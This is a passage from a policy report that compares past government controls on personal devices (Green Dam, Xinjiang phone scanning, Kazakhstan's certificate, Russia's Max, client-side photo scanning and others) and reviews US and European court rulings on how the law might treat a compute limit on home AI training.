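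China's order to install the Green Dam filter met strong opposition at home and abroad. In surveys on four Chinese web portals, more than four in five respondents said they would not use the filter or would remove it. Two Beijing lawyers demanded official documents about it, and 19 foreign trade associations objected. The ministry postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect. In August the minister announced that most consumers would not be required to have the filter, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Officially "Uninstalls" Green Dam Internet* (2009). Schools and internet cafes still had to install it, but OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009) reported that some had never done so and others had removed it.

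The first version of Green Dam that outsiders tested already included political terms, so protecting children was at best part of its purpose. This makes it a weak example of function creep, although it is often cited as one.

### Phone scanning in Xinjiang

In July 2017 a district government in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, a region in western China with a large Muslim population, told phone users to install an app called Jingwang, which it said would stop them from accessing terrorist information. Global Voices' *China's Xinjiang Residents Are Being Forced to Install Surveillance Apps* (2017) reports that the police notice also covered "illegal religious" activity and harmful ebooks and documents. According to a Chinese news account on Twitter, residents had ten days to comply, and police at checkpoints could detain anyone without the app for ten days.

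The Jingwang app downloads a list of file hashes from a server, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jingwang Weishi*. BuzzFeed News' *China Is Forcing People To Download An App* reports that the app searches the phone for photos, recordings and videos, hashes them, and sends the information to an outside server. It also records the phone's number and hardware identifiers. The owner can't tell from a list of hashes which files the government has banned, and the server can supply a new list at any time. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App* adds that the app sent its data unencrypted, so others on the network could read it.

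Radio Free Asia also reported that police arrested ten Kazakh women over messages in a private group chat soon after the women installed the app. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the app exposed them. Leaked records from Urumqi, which Human Rights Watch examined in 2023, are better evidence of how police used phone scanning. They cover nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones. Over half of the distinct files that matched the police's list were ordinary religious material, such as readings of the Quran.

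The scanning was also part of a larger system. Cure53, a security firm, studied an app that border guards put on foreigners' phones. Its *BXA report* cites a memo saying that the same server hosted that app as well as Jingwang and the app for Xinjiang's main police database. According to Cure53's *XJ1 report*, that database combines personal data and flags people whom officials might consider threatening. No court or legislature is known to have ended the scanning.

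### Signed files in North Korea

North Korea openly bans unapproved foreign media, so it needs no other pretext for controlling devices. Its Woolim tablet opens only files that the government has approved and signed, or files that the owner created on the tablet and the tablet signed, such as photographs. Insinuator's *Woolim lifting the fog on DPRKs latest tablet PC* (2016), by researchers who took one apart, also describes a list of permitted apps and a log of visited pages and opened programs, which the owner can read but not delete.

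The North Korean tablet's own signature contains the device's hardware number and the identity of its SIM card, according to the slides of *Exploring North Koreas Survelliance Technology*. Red Star, North Korea's operating system for PCs, similarly marks every document and media file on the computer and on any memory stick plugged into it, even if nobody opens them. Silicon UK's *North Korean OS Tracks Users’ Files* reports that the system restarts if someone tries to disable its firewall or antivirus program. The researchers could not find out how many North Koreans use it.

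These marks accumulate as files pass from person to person. 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2017) explains that anyone who gets the last copy of a file can reconstruct the chain, and could map whole social networks by doing this for many files. The marks matter less on the Woolim because its users can't share files directly.

These controls work without the device reporting to the police over the internet. Police who seize a tablet can read its log, and the tablet won't play an unapproved film even if nobody is watching. The system applies the signed-code design for AI chips to every file, and the government holds the key.

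### Kazakhstan's certificate

When a browser connects to a website securely, it checks a certificate that proves the site's identity. The browser accepts the certificate if an authority on its built-in list has signed it. If a government persuades people to add its own authority to the list, it can pose as any website to them, decrypt and read what they send, then re-encrypt it and pass it on to the real site.

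In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan texted customers telling them to install a government certificate, and interception of HTTPS traffic began the same day, according to *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020). The interception continued on and off for three weeks and targeted 37 internet domains, mainly social media and communication services.

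Kazakh officials said the government's certificate could work as a parental control. Qurium's *Kazakhstan imposes users to install government controlled certificate* points out that sites can be blocked less intrusively. bne IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan attempts to spy on citizens’ web use* (2019) noted that the scheme followed large protests during the June presidential election. The timing and the targets suggest political surveillance, but there is no public record of what the government did with the messages.

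The Kazakh government stopped the scheme in August, called it a successful pilot and said it might use it again, according to EFF. Google, Mozilla and Apple then made their browsers reject the certificate. Mozilla had already refused to include a Kazakh certificate authority in its browser in 2016, partly because of evidence of interception, a spokesperson told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). When Kazakhstan introduced a new certificate in December 2020, the browser companies blocked that one too.

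### Russia's messenger

Since April 2021 a Russian law has required sellers to pre-install Russian software on phones, computers and smart televisions. Its sponsors said it would help domestic developers and people who found it difficult to install apps. In September 2025 the government added Max, a messenger made by the social media company VK, to the apps required on every new phone and tablet.

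Use of Russia's Max messenger app is officially voluntary, but NDTV's *Russia Promotes Max Messenger App As WhatsApp, Telegram Face Bans* describes pressure from schools, employers and online state services. One doctor who felt forced to use Max planned to put it on a second phone. After Russia blocked WhatsApp in February 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman called Max "an accessible alternative", according to Hindustan Times' *Surveillance tool or accessible messenger*. In March, Max had over 100 million users by its own count.

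InterSecLab studied the app for nine weeks and found that VK's servers can read every message. *The Max Messenger* (2026), its report, also says that VK can switch on functions for a single account, such as extra logging and detecting VPNs (tools for getting around blocks), without an update and without the user seeing the change. Two people with the same version may therefore be running very different software. InterSecLab found no evidence that VK or the state had used any of these functions against a particular person, but testing a few phones can't rule it out, because VK might not have used the functions on those phones.

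In August, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал (2026) reported in *Кремль бросил вызов Apple* that Russian authorities had opened a case against Apple for not pre-installing Max. As in Kazakhstan, a foreign company was an obstacle to government control of people's devices.

Russia is a better example of function creep than Green Dam. The government introduced a law that was supposed to promote Russian software, and later used it to put a messenger the state can monitor on every new phone.

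### Printers and copiers

Many colour laser printers cover each page with a pattern of tiny, almost invisible yellow dots. In 2005 outside researchers decoded one Xerox pattern and found that it contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Manufacturers had added the dots to help governments trace forged banknotes, without telling their customers. No American law is known to require the dots, but companies still use them.

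In 2017 the news site The Intercept published scans of a secret American report on Russian interference in elections. Readers found tracking dots on the scans that showed which printer had produced the pages and when. The government convicted Reality Winner, a contractor, of leaking the report, but it probably found her through its own records rather than the dots. Those records showed that only six people had printed the report, and that she had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. Still, the dots were meant for catching forgers, and they could clearly also help to catch a journalist's source.

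Banknote detection is a much narrower control. Many notes carry a pattern of small circles, and colour copiers that detect it won't copy the note. Since 2003 the image editor Photoshop has also blocked users from opening some images of banknotes, using code that a group of central banks supplies without revealing how it works. These checks run on the user's machine and don't report anyone. In more than twenty years, no government is known to have used them for anything other than protecting banknotes.

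Some American states want 3D printers to block the printing of guns. Police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026), which doesn't specify how many were 3D printed. New York passed a law in May 2026 under which printers would compare every design with a library of gun parts and reject anything similar, starting in 2029 at the earliest. The state also made it a crime to unlawfully possess or distribute blueprints for illegal guns, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026).

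California followed in September with a weaker law. Its gun-blocking requirement for 3D printers takes effect only if ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a suitable standard and the state's justice department decides that the standard shows the technology is feasible. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking for one. Before passing the bill, legislators removed provisions including a public list of approved printers and fines of up to $25,000 per violation (*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law*, 2026). The law exempts existing printers, and the software could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun parts (Udinmwen, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, 2026). Colorado and Washington have considered similar rules.

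These laws are the closest democratic parallel to a control on home AI training, since both would require a machine in someone's house to identify what its owner is making. Both also face the technical problem that a tube can be a gun barrel or a piece of plumbing, and a training script can be dangerous or harmless. Regulators haven't settled whether printers would check designs themselves or send them to a company's server, which would let the company see everything people print.

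### Scanning private photos and messages

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compare each photo's fingerprint with a list from child-protection organisations. Apple would be able to examine the matching photos only after about 30 matches, and claimed that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. Apple would use only fingerprints that organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied, to stop a single government from adding other pictures. Users could not see which images the list covered.

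Two weeks later, outsiders who had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software showed that two completely different images could have the same fingerprint. This damaged confidence in the system but didn't defeat it, because Apple also planned a second check on its servers and a human review. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after protests from customers and civil-liberties groups, and abandoned it in December 2022. It later argued against such scanning, saying that searching for one kind of content opens the way to searching for others.

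*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Anderson and thirteen other security researchers, makes the general case against scanning on the device. It argues that a scanner on every phone searches people whom nobody suspects, unlike a court order for one suspect's messages. The scanner looks for whatever is on its list, so replacing images of abuse with political cartoons would require no new software. The public can't check the list because it has to stay secret, partly because publishing illegal images would be a crime. Criminals can also study the scanner on their own phones and learn how to avoid it.

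Two senior British intelligence officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, replied in 2022 that engineers could make such scanning safe in many situations, for instance by having several independent organisations vouch for the list. This would make secret additions to the list harder, but it protects people only while the organisations remain independent, and a future government could replace them or change the law they work under.

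The European Commission's proposal of May 2022, which critics call "Chat Control", went further than Apple. It would have let authorities order messaging services to scan for child abuse images and for adults grooming children, even in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can normally read. In practice, scanning encrypted messages would have meant scanning them on people's phones. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages, and in October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing the talks between member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

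A separate temporary rule, which allowed companies to scan voluntarily, expired in April 2026 after Parliament declined to extend it. In July, 314 members voted to reject its return and 276 to accept it, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* (2026), but rejection at that stage required 360 votes, so the rule came back with new limits that Parliament had demanded. Companies such as Google and Meta may scan unencrypted messages until April 2028. The earlier rule allowed scanning on the device, but the new one excludes on-device scanning for end-to-end encrypted messages, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

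The permanent law was still under negotiation at the start of December 2026. Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) reported that documents leaked in June showed a provisional deal to exclude encrypted content, and that the member states' own lawyers considered scanning without suspicion unlawful. A sixth round of talks in September ended without agreement on scanning private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Parliament wanted scanning limited to particular suspects, with a judge's approval. By late November, negotiators were apparently considering how to get around Parliament's negotiating team, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026).

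*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (anoni.net community, 2026) lists the other main dispute as whether companies may look for new material and grooming as well as known images. This would be a substantial extension, because a fingerprint finds a copy of a picture that somebody has already classified, while a program looking for grooming has to judge what a conversation means and will be wrong more often.

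### India's withdrawn order

In late November 2025, India's telecommunications department ordered phone makers to pre-install Sanchar Saathi, a state app for reporting fraud and tracing stolen phones. The department gave them 90 days and told them to add the app to existing phones through software updates and ensure that its functions could not be disabled. Opposition politicians and privacy groups called it a surveillance tool, and Apple reportedly planned to refuse. The minister responsible said that people could delete the app, which appeared to contradict the order. The government withdrew the order within a week, saying the app was popular enough that it did not need to be mandatory.

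### Which features went with repression

The table compares the eleven cases.

| Case | Was content read? | Did reports leave the device? | Could the rules change secretly? | Could courts or the public reverse it? | Political use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Dam | Yes, including typed text | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, for most home PCs | Yes, from the start |
| Xinjiang's phone scanning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
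| North Korea's signed files | Signatures and a log of activity | Not shown | Yes | No | Yes, openly |
| Kazakhstan's certificate | Yes | Yes, through intercepted traffic | Yes | Not directly; browser makers blocked it | Suspected |
| Russia's Max | Yes, on VK's servers | Yes | Yes, for one user at a time | No | Possible, not shown |
| Tracking dots | No | Only on printed pages | Introduced secretly | Not so far | None shown |
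| Banknote detection | Yes | No | Yes, in software | Not so far | None known |
| Apple's photo scanning | Yes | After about 30 matches | Partly | Yes | Never began |
| EU message scanning | Yes, if unencrypted | Yes | Yes, in companies' lists | Yes | None known |
| India's state app | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, by update | Yes | Never compulsory |
| 3D-printer laws | Would be | Undecided | Undecided | Yes | Not in force |

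Eight of these controls came into use. Governments used three of them against political or religious expression, and there is reason to suspect they used two more the same way. All five were in authoritarian states.

Reading content doesn't distinguish these five cases from the rest, since a copier that detects banknotes also reads what people put in it. Sending reports doesn't distinguish them either. Green Dam closed people's browsers and North Korea's tablets block foreign films, but there is no sign that either reports this to anyone. This matters for the proposal that a graphics card could classify its own work and send out only the result, because the card could enforce a new rule just as well if a government changed what it detects.

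In all five cases, the authorities could change the rules without users knowing. Some democratic controls also allowed this, but their targets were narrower and more people could object. The clearest difference is whether anyone outside the government could stop the control. That difference partly restates the one between democracies and dictatorships, so it can't show that a right of appeal would by itself prevent abuse. Green Dam is the most informative exception, because public protest worked even in China. The protest worked partly because anyone could download the program, test it and publish the results. Max's developers have made this much harder.

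True function creep is less common in these cases than deliberate political use from the beginning. It does happen in democracies, though the clearest example involves a network filter rather than a control on a device. The British telecoms company BT built the filter, called Cleanfeed, in 2004 to block child abuse images. In 2011 a court ordered BT to use it against a site that helped people find pirated films. The court could make the order partly because the filter already existed, though this was a public decision about illegal copying and very far from what happened in Xinjiang.

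A compute limit on home computers would probably need rules that change often. Banknote detection could stay narrow because central banks print a fixed pattern on their notes for machines to recognise, but AI training has no such mark and its methods change every year. A regulator would also be tempted to keep the details of its detector secret so that people couldn't design training runs to avoid it. All five authoritarian cases had secret, changeable rules. Publishing every update and letting outsiders test it would reduce the danger, but would also help people evade the limit.

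Eleven cases can't show how likely abuse is, because people know about these controls largely through the scandals they caused, and controls that cause no scandal get less attention. Since 2000, for example, American law has required most televisions to contain a chip that lets parents block programmes, and nobody has used it for political censorship. If there are many controls like this, the true rate of abuse is lower than three in eight. It could also be higher, because the count misses abuse that governments kept quiet.

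The cases also don't show that a compute limit would cause repression. China and North Korea already scan and lock devices, and a government that wants to repress its people may not need AI as an excuse. A limit would make more difference to governments that want such controls but can't get them. Kazakhstan could order its people to install a certificate, but it couldn't make Mozilla, Google and Apple accept it. A treaty that required manufacturers everywhere to build a control into their chips, and gave each government the power to operate it at home, would remove that obstacle.

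## Court rulings on compulsory monitoring of personal devices

In a democracy, judges are usually best placed to stop a government from misusing a compute limit on home computers. No court has ruled on such a limit, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about phones, cars, encryption and heat cameras. The outcome would depend heavily on the limit's design. A fixed cap would prevent a chip from doing more than a set amount of work, without reporting anything. Attestation would show the state which software a computer had started, and workload inspection would examine what the computer was doing.

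### What counts as a search in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". A judge first decides whether the government has conducted a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on something that a person tries to keep private and that society accepts as private.

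In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents pointed a heat camera at a house from the street and found part of it unusually warm because the owner was growing cannabis under lamps. The Supreme Court held that using the camera was a search, although it showed only heat. Eleven graphics cards training a model give off about as much heat as four large growing lamps, and police would also need a warrant to scan a house for them with a heat camera.

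In Riley v. California (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of someone they had arrested, because a phone holds so much information about its owner. Carpenter v. United States (2018) extended the warrant requirement to a phone company's records of where a suspect's phone had been over seven days.

In the latest ruling, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that police had carried out a search by obtaining phone location records from Google. After a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, police got a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. Google first gave them an hour of anonymous location records for 19 users, then two hours of records for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

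The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count, but the majority replied that the amount makes no difference. The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, an older rule that lets police obtain bank records and lists of dialled numbers without a warrant because the customer has already shared them with a company. The majority refused to apply this rule to ordinary phone use, since almost everything people do on a phone involves some company's servers.

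Compulsory attestation reports would come from inside people's homes and show when someone was using the computer. A state's likely argument that a few fingerprints of system software reveal almost nothing therefore looks weak after *Kyllo* and *Chatrie*. Making the reports anonymous might not help either. Google's first set of records in *Chatrie* had no names on it, and the majority didn't treat that as a reason to conclude that no search had occurred.

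Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but preferred to ask whether the government had searched Chatrie's own papers or effects. His approach suits a home computer even better than it suits location records on Google's servers, because the computer clearly belongs to the person being monitored.

It also matters whether the monitor is installed before or after someone buys the device. In United States v. Karo, decided in 1984, drug agents arranged with a seller to hide a radio beeper in a can of ether before the buyer collected it. The court held that handing over the can violated nobody's rights, but that monitoring the beeper inside a house was a search. In a 2012 case, agents attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's own car, and the court held that attaching it to gather information was a search. By analogy, the state could probably require manufacturers to build a monitor into new graphics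 cards, but collecting its reports from people's homes would be a search. Forcing a monitoring update onto a card someone already owns would be more like attaching the tracker.

A fixed cap gathers no information, so none of these rulings would make it a search.

A detector that reports only a yes-or-no result is harder to classify. In 2005 the court held that leading a drug-sniffing dog around a stopped car was not a search, because the dog reacts only to illegal drugs and nobody has a right to hide those. The same reasoning might cover a detector that reacted only to forbidden training. But existing detectors react to any training, and nearly all training is lawful. This makes them more like the heat camera in Kyllo, which the court distinguished from the dog because it can also reveal lawful activity. In 2013 the court held that taking a dog to somebody's front door to sniff for drugs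 was a search, so a detector inside the home would probably count as one too.

### Whether a search without suspicion can be reasonable

In an ordinary criminal investigation, police need a warrant, and the judge must find a fair probability that the place they want to search contains evidence. A detector's flag would often not meet that standard. No judge should authorise a home search based only on a flag if just one flag in a thousand is right, as in the earlier example with a billion devices, but a judge might well do so if half are right. The Supreme Court has declined to give a numerical threshold, but in 2003 it upheld one man's arrest after police found cocaine in a car and arrested all three men inside, which suggests that odds of about one in three can be enough.

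The detector would also have to examine everybody before anyone was a suspect. Chatrie's lawyers compared the first stage of the Google search to an unconstitutional general warrant, and the U.S. Supreme Court left that question to a lower court. According to EFF, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Fourth Amendment categorically prohibits warrants for this kind of search. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the later stages were unlawful, because the police chose whose records to examine more closely without going back to a judge. A regulator that chose which flagged homes to visit without a judge's approval would face the same objection.

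American courts allow some searches without suspicion of a particular person. Since 1967, housing inspectors have been able to get a warrant for a whole area on general grounds such as the age of its buildings, partly because they are looking for hazards such as faulty wiring, not evidence of crime. In a few closely regulated industries, officials may not need a warrant. The Supreme Court listed four in 2015 (selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a car scrapyard) and refused to add hotels. A court could plausibly add large AI data centres to the list, but it would be very unlikely to add private homes.

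The closest precedent for a compulsory monitor in a privately owned machine is the American law requiring most long-distance truck drivers to use a device that automatically records their driving hours. A federal appeals court upheld this requirement in 2016 because trucking was already closely regulated. In 2023 another appeals court struck down a rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry GPS trackers, partly because Congress hadn't authorised it. A compute regulator would therefore want an explicit statute before requiring a similar device in PCs.

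Courts also make an exception for "special needs" beyond ordinary policing, such as drug tests for school athletes. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down roadblocks where Indianapolis police looked for drugs. About one stop in eleven led to an arrest, but the court ruled that the exception didn't apply because the roadblocks' main purpose was to catch criminals. It added that police could almost certainly set up a roadblock to prevent an imminent terrorist attack. In 2006 an appeals court upheld random bag searches on the New York subway.

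These terrorism cases are the government's best argument for monitoring home computers, because the monitoring would also be meant to prevent a disaster. But the subway searches were brief, and passengers could refuse and leave the station. Monitoring a computer would continue for years inside the home, where the law protects privacy most strongly, and owners could refuse only by giving up the computer. A court might also see the scheme as ordinary policing if it relied on prosecuting offenders. The Supreme Court ruled for that reason in 2001 against a hospital that tested pregnant patients for drugs and passed the results to the police.

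### Reporting by cloud companies and by home computers

In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) examines what the US Constitution would let the state demand from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies record how much computing power each customer uses in order to run their business, so Lu reasons that customers can hardly expect that figure to stay private. But encrypting data and keeping the keys is like locking a briefcase, and Lu argues that the state may need a warrant to look inside.

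A cloud customer's usage total is the provider's business record, which makes it easy for the state to demand. That reason doesn't apply to a home computer, because no company keeps a record of its use. The state would have to make the graphics card count its own use, and the total would come from inside a house. Lu recommends chip firmware that collects only what a regulator needs. On a home computer, this could help persuade a court that the search was reasonable, but it would probably still be a search.

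A case about electricity meters suggests how limited a lawful scheme might have to be. Naperville, Illinois, installed meters that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes, and residents had no practical way to opt out. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that this was a search, since the readings could show what people were doing at home. It found the search reasonable because the city wanted to run its grid better and had no plans to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or the police could easily get them.

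A yearly total of a graphics card's computation would reveal much less than the 35,000 or so readings a smart electricity meter takes in a year. A court might well accept collection of that total if it went to a regulator that couldn't pass it to the police. But a compute limit with criminal penalties would need some way to act on a suspicious total, and that would weaken the comparison with the Naperville smart meter case.

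The state might instead leave the monitoring to manufacturers, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those who act for it. Lu uses cases about child abuse images to explain why this would probably fail. American law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to look, so courts have treated the companies' searches as private. A company that the law required to search its customers' data would be more like a government agent. Appeals courts also disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a program has flagged but no employee has looked at.

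Having users agree to monitoring is unlikely to solve the problem either. Some courts have held that customers gave up their privacy by accepting a company's terms of service, while others have refused to treat the terms as decisive. Consent must be voluntary, and it would hardly be voluntary if every graphics card on sale required it.

Requiring people to register graphics cards they already own raises a different problem, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. In 1968 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had failed to register an illegal gun, because registering it would have amounted to a confession. A state that wants a register of graphics cards should therefore create it while owning them is still lawful, or promise not to use it against the people who sign up.

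### Software as speech

In the 1990s the American government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, holding that the program's source code was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew that opinion, as Lu notes, so it isn't binding. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code.

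Judges distinguish between code that expresses ideas and code that only performs a task. In the case over the DVD program mentioned earlier, an appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the ban on posting it, because the ban targeted what the program did. Courts would probably uphold a rule against training above a certain number of FLOP on similar grounds.

A closed list of approved programs would be much harder to defend because it closely resembles the licensing system that Bernstein challenged. A fixed cap would be safer if it counted operations and didn't require anyone to approve software.

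The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things. Under a test from 1985, the state may require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu argues that requiring a company to disclose the amount of compute in a training run passes this test, but that requiring its opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not.

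Lu also argues that forcing a cloud company to write software that decrypts its customers' data would be unconstitutional, because the company would have to produce code that contradicts its public position on privacy. A court would apply strict scrutiny, its hardest test, which requires the state to show that the measure is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a general backdoor would fail because it would expose everyone's data to catch a few people, who could add their own encryption. No court has settled the question. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to get into a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the court ruled.

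The argument about usage figures is convincing, but the one about decryption is less so because it depends partly on companies' promises to their customers. Nvidia, for example, has publicly promised that its chips contain no kill switches. If such a promise could turn a safety requirement into compelled speech, a carmaker could escape a rule requiring seat-belt alarms by announcing that it disapproved of the alarms. Owners of home computers would do better to rely on the Fourth Amendment.

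### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European courts spend less time on whether monitoring counts as a search, because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and most official collection of personal data interferes with it. The dispute is usually about whether the interference is justified. The monitoring must have a clear basis in published law (legality) and serve an aim such as national security. It must also be necessary, usually meaning that no milder measure would do, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the harm.

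In two judgments against Britain and Sweden in May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held that states may intercept international communications in bulk to protect national security, even when the people affected aren't suspects. But it required independent approval at the start, supervision throughout and an independent review afterwards, and it found that both countries' systems fell short. The court reasoned that the intrusion grows at each stage, from collecting messages automatically to having an analyst read them. By that reasoning, a detector that deletes its readings at once would be easier to justify than one that stores them.

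In Podchasov v. Russia, decided in February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian law that required messaging services to store people's messages and help the security service decrypt them. Telegram had objected that it couldn't decrypt the messages of a few terrorism suspects without weakening encryption for all its users. The court agreed and found the decryption requirement disproportionate. The ruling is a serious difficulty for attestation and inspection if they require a secret way into every computer, but it matters less for a cap that leaves encryption alone.

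The EU Court of Justice has been stricter about blanket collection. In 2014 it struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everybody's communications, and in 2016 it ruled out general retention even for fighting serious crime. In 2020 it made an exception for states facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". They may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body.

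The same 2020 judgment dealt with French algorithms that scanned everyone's communications records for signs of terrorism, which is fairly close to running a detector on every computer. The court allowed them under similar conditions and required a person to check each match before the authorities acted on it. In a 2022 case on airline passenger data, the court noted that at least five out of six automatic matches had proved wrong on review, but it let the system continue with tighter limits. A high rate of false alarms might therefore not be enough on its own for the court to reject a monitoring system, although a false alarm that leads to a home visit is much more serious than one that leads to a second look at a passenger list.

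Germany recognises the right most relevant to home computers. In 2008 its Constitutional Court struck down a state law that let intelligence officers secretly hack into people's computers, and recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's own IT systems. This right protects against interference with how a computer works as well as the reading of its files. The ruling concerned secret hacking, so it is unclear how far the right would restrict a control that the law openly requires in every new device.

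| Design | Likely view of American courts | Likely view of European courts | Main untested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Not a search; a speech problem if officials must approve programs | Mainly an issue of property, since no data leaves the device | Whether a control the owner can't remove violates the German right |
| Attestation | Probably a search of the home | Interference with private life that needs clear law and independent oversight | Whether reports on system software alone are limited enough to demand from everyone |
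| Workload inspection | A search that normally needs a warrant | Possible against particular suspects; for everyone, only under a serious threat to security | Whether it helps that a detector sends out only a verdict |

### How courts would weigh a risk of extinction

Any government could easily convince a judge that preventing human extinction is a legitimate aim. The 2008 German ruling allows secret access to a computer to protect public interests on which "the foundations of human existence" depend, but it requires facts that point to a danger from particular people and, normally, a judge's order.

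After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police compared records on millions of people to look for hidden terrorists. The same court ruled in 2006 that a general threat of terrorism did not justify this and that the police needed facts showing a concrete danger. A warning that an unidentified person might train a catastrophic model looks much more like a general threat than a concrete danger.

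In Dennis v. United States (1951), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of leaders of the Communist Party. Its leading opinion asked whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified the restriction on speech. This test would have favoured the government, because even a tiny probability of everyone's death could justify almost any restriction. In 1969 the court adopted a much stricter rule, under which the state may punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

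Judges often defer to the government on national security. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful uses of the law, and accepted the government's prediction that such help would free up resources for violence. A court might give similar weight to an official finding that training AI models on home computers could be catastrophic, especially if independent scientists supported it.

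Even if courts deferred to the government on the size of the danger, they would still have to decide whether monitoring would reduce it. Lawyers for computer owners would argue that people could evade monitoring by keeping machines offline or hiding graphics cards, so the state would be watching everyone except the people it needed to find. The government could reply that the law doesn't require a measure to work perfectly. It would struggle more to explain why it needed to inspect people's computers if a fixed cap, together with supervision of data centres, would work nearly as well. Evidence that a good cap is technically possible therefore weakens the legal case for the more intrusive designs.

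### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes, and it defines those resources broadly enough to cover any hardware or software. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", which is essentially strict scrutiny.

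The act gives four examples of compelling interests: risk plans for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centres. The list isn't exhaustive, so a court could also count preventing a catastrophe as a compelling interest. The act's preamble acknowledges industry leaders' warnings that some uses of powerful computing pose high risks to public health and safety.

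The words "for lawful purposes" may be a large loophole. If the state made training above a limit a crime, it could argue that the act doesn't protect people who exceed the limit. That argument wouldn't justify monitoring everyone else, whose computer use would still be lawful. The act also binds only state and local government, and isn't written to override federal law.

The State Policy Network, which supports right-to-compute laws, describes Montana as the first state to pass one in *Right to Compute Explained*. A similar bill in New Hampshire failed to become law in 2026 and went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* was still in a House committee in March 2026.

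A federal compute limit would override Montana's law wherever the two conflicted. Congress could very probably pass one under its power over commerce between the states, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 covers even cannabis that patients grow at home for their own use. But the court held in 1997 that Congress couldn't order local police to run background checks on gun buyers. Montana could therefore refuse to let its police carry out home inspections, and the federal government would have to find its own inspectors.

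### What a treaty could override

A treaty like the MIRI draft would also override state laws. In 1920 the Supreme Court let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down an earlier law passed without a treaty. But a treaty can't override the Bill of Rights, so it couldn't authorize attestation that violated the Fourth Amendment. In 1957 the court ruled that agreements with foreign governments couldn't justify trying soldiers' wives before military courts without a jury.

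The court may also narrowly interpret a law that implements a treaty. In 2014 it overturned the conviction of a woman charged under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She had spread irritating chemicals on surfaces that her husband's lover would touch, and the court doubted that Congress had meant the law to cover such a local crime. Prosecuting a hobbyist under a vague law on AI training might fail for the same reason.

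The Chemical Weapons Convention, another model for inspections, lets international inspectors into private sites but allows each country to take account of its own constitutional rules on searches. American law requires the government to get a warrant if the owner refuses entry. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement fairly easily for data centres. To get a warrant for a home, though, the government would again have the problem of finding good evidence against a particular owner.

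European courts have been just as unwilling to let treaties override rights. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice blocked an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because parts of it violated fundamental rights, and the two sides had to renegotiate it.

Chinese courts have no power to strike down national legislation. In a coalition led by the United States and China, judges could therefore stop home inspections in the United States but not in China. This might make each side doubt the other. For example, if American officials said they had to obey a court order, Chinese officials might suspect that the order was an excuse.

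### Emergency powers

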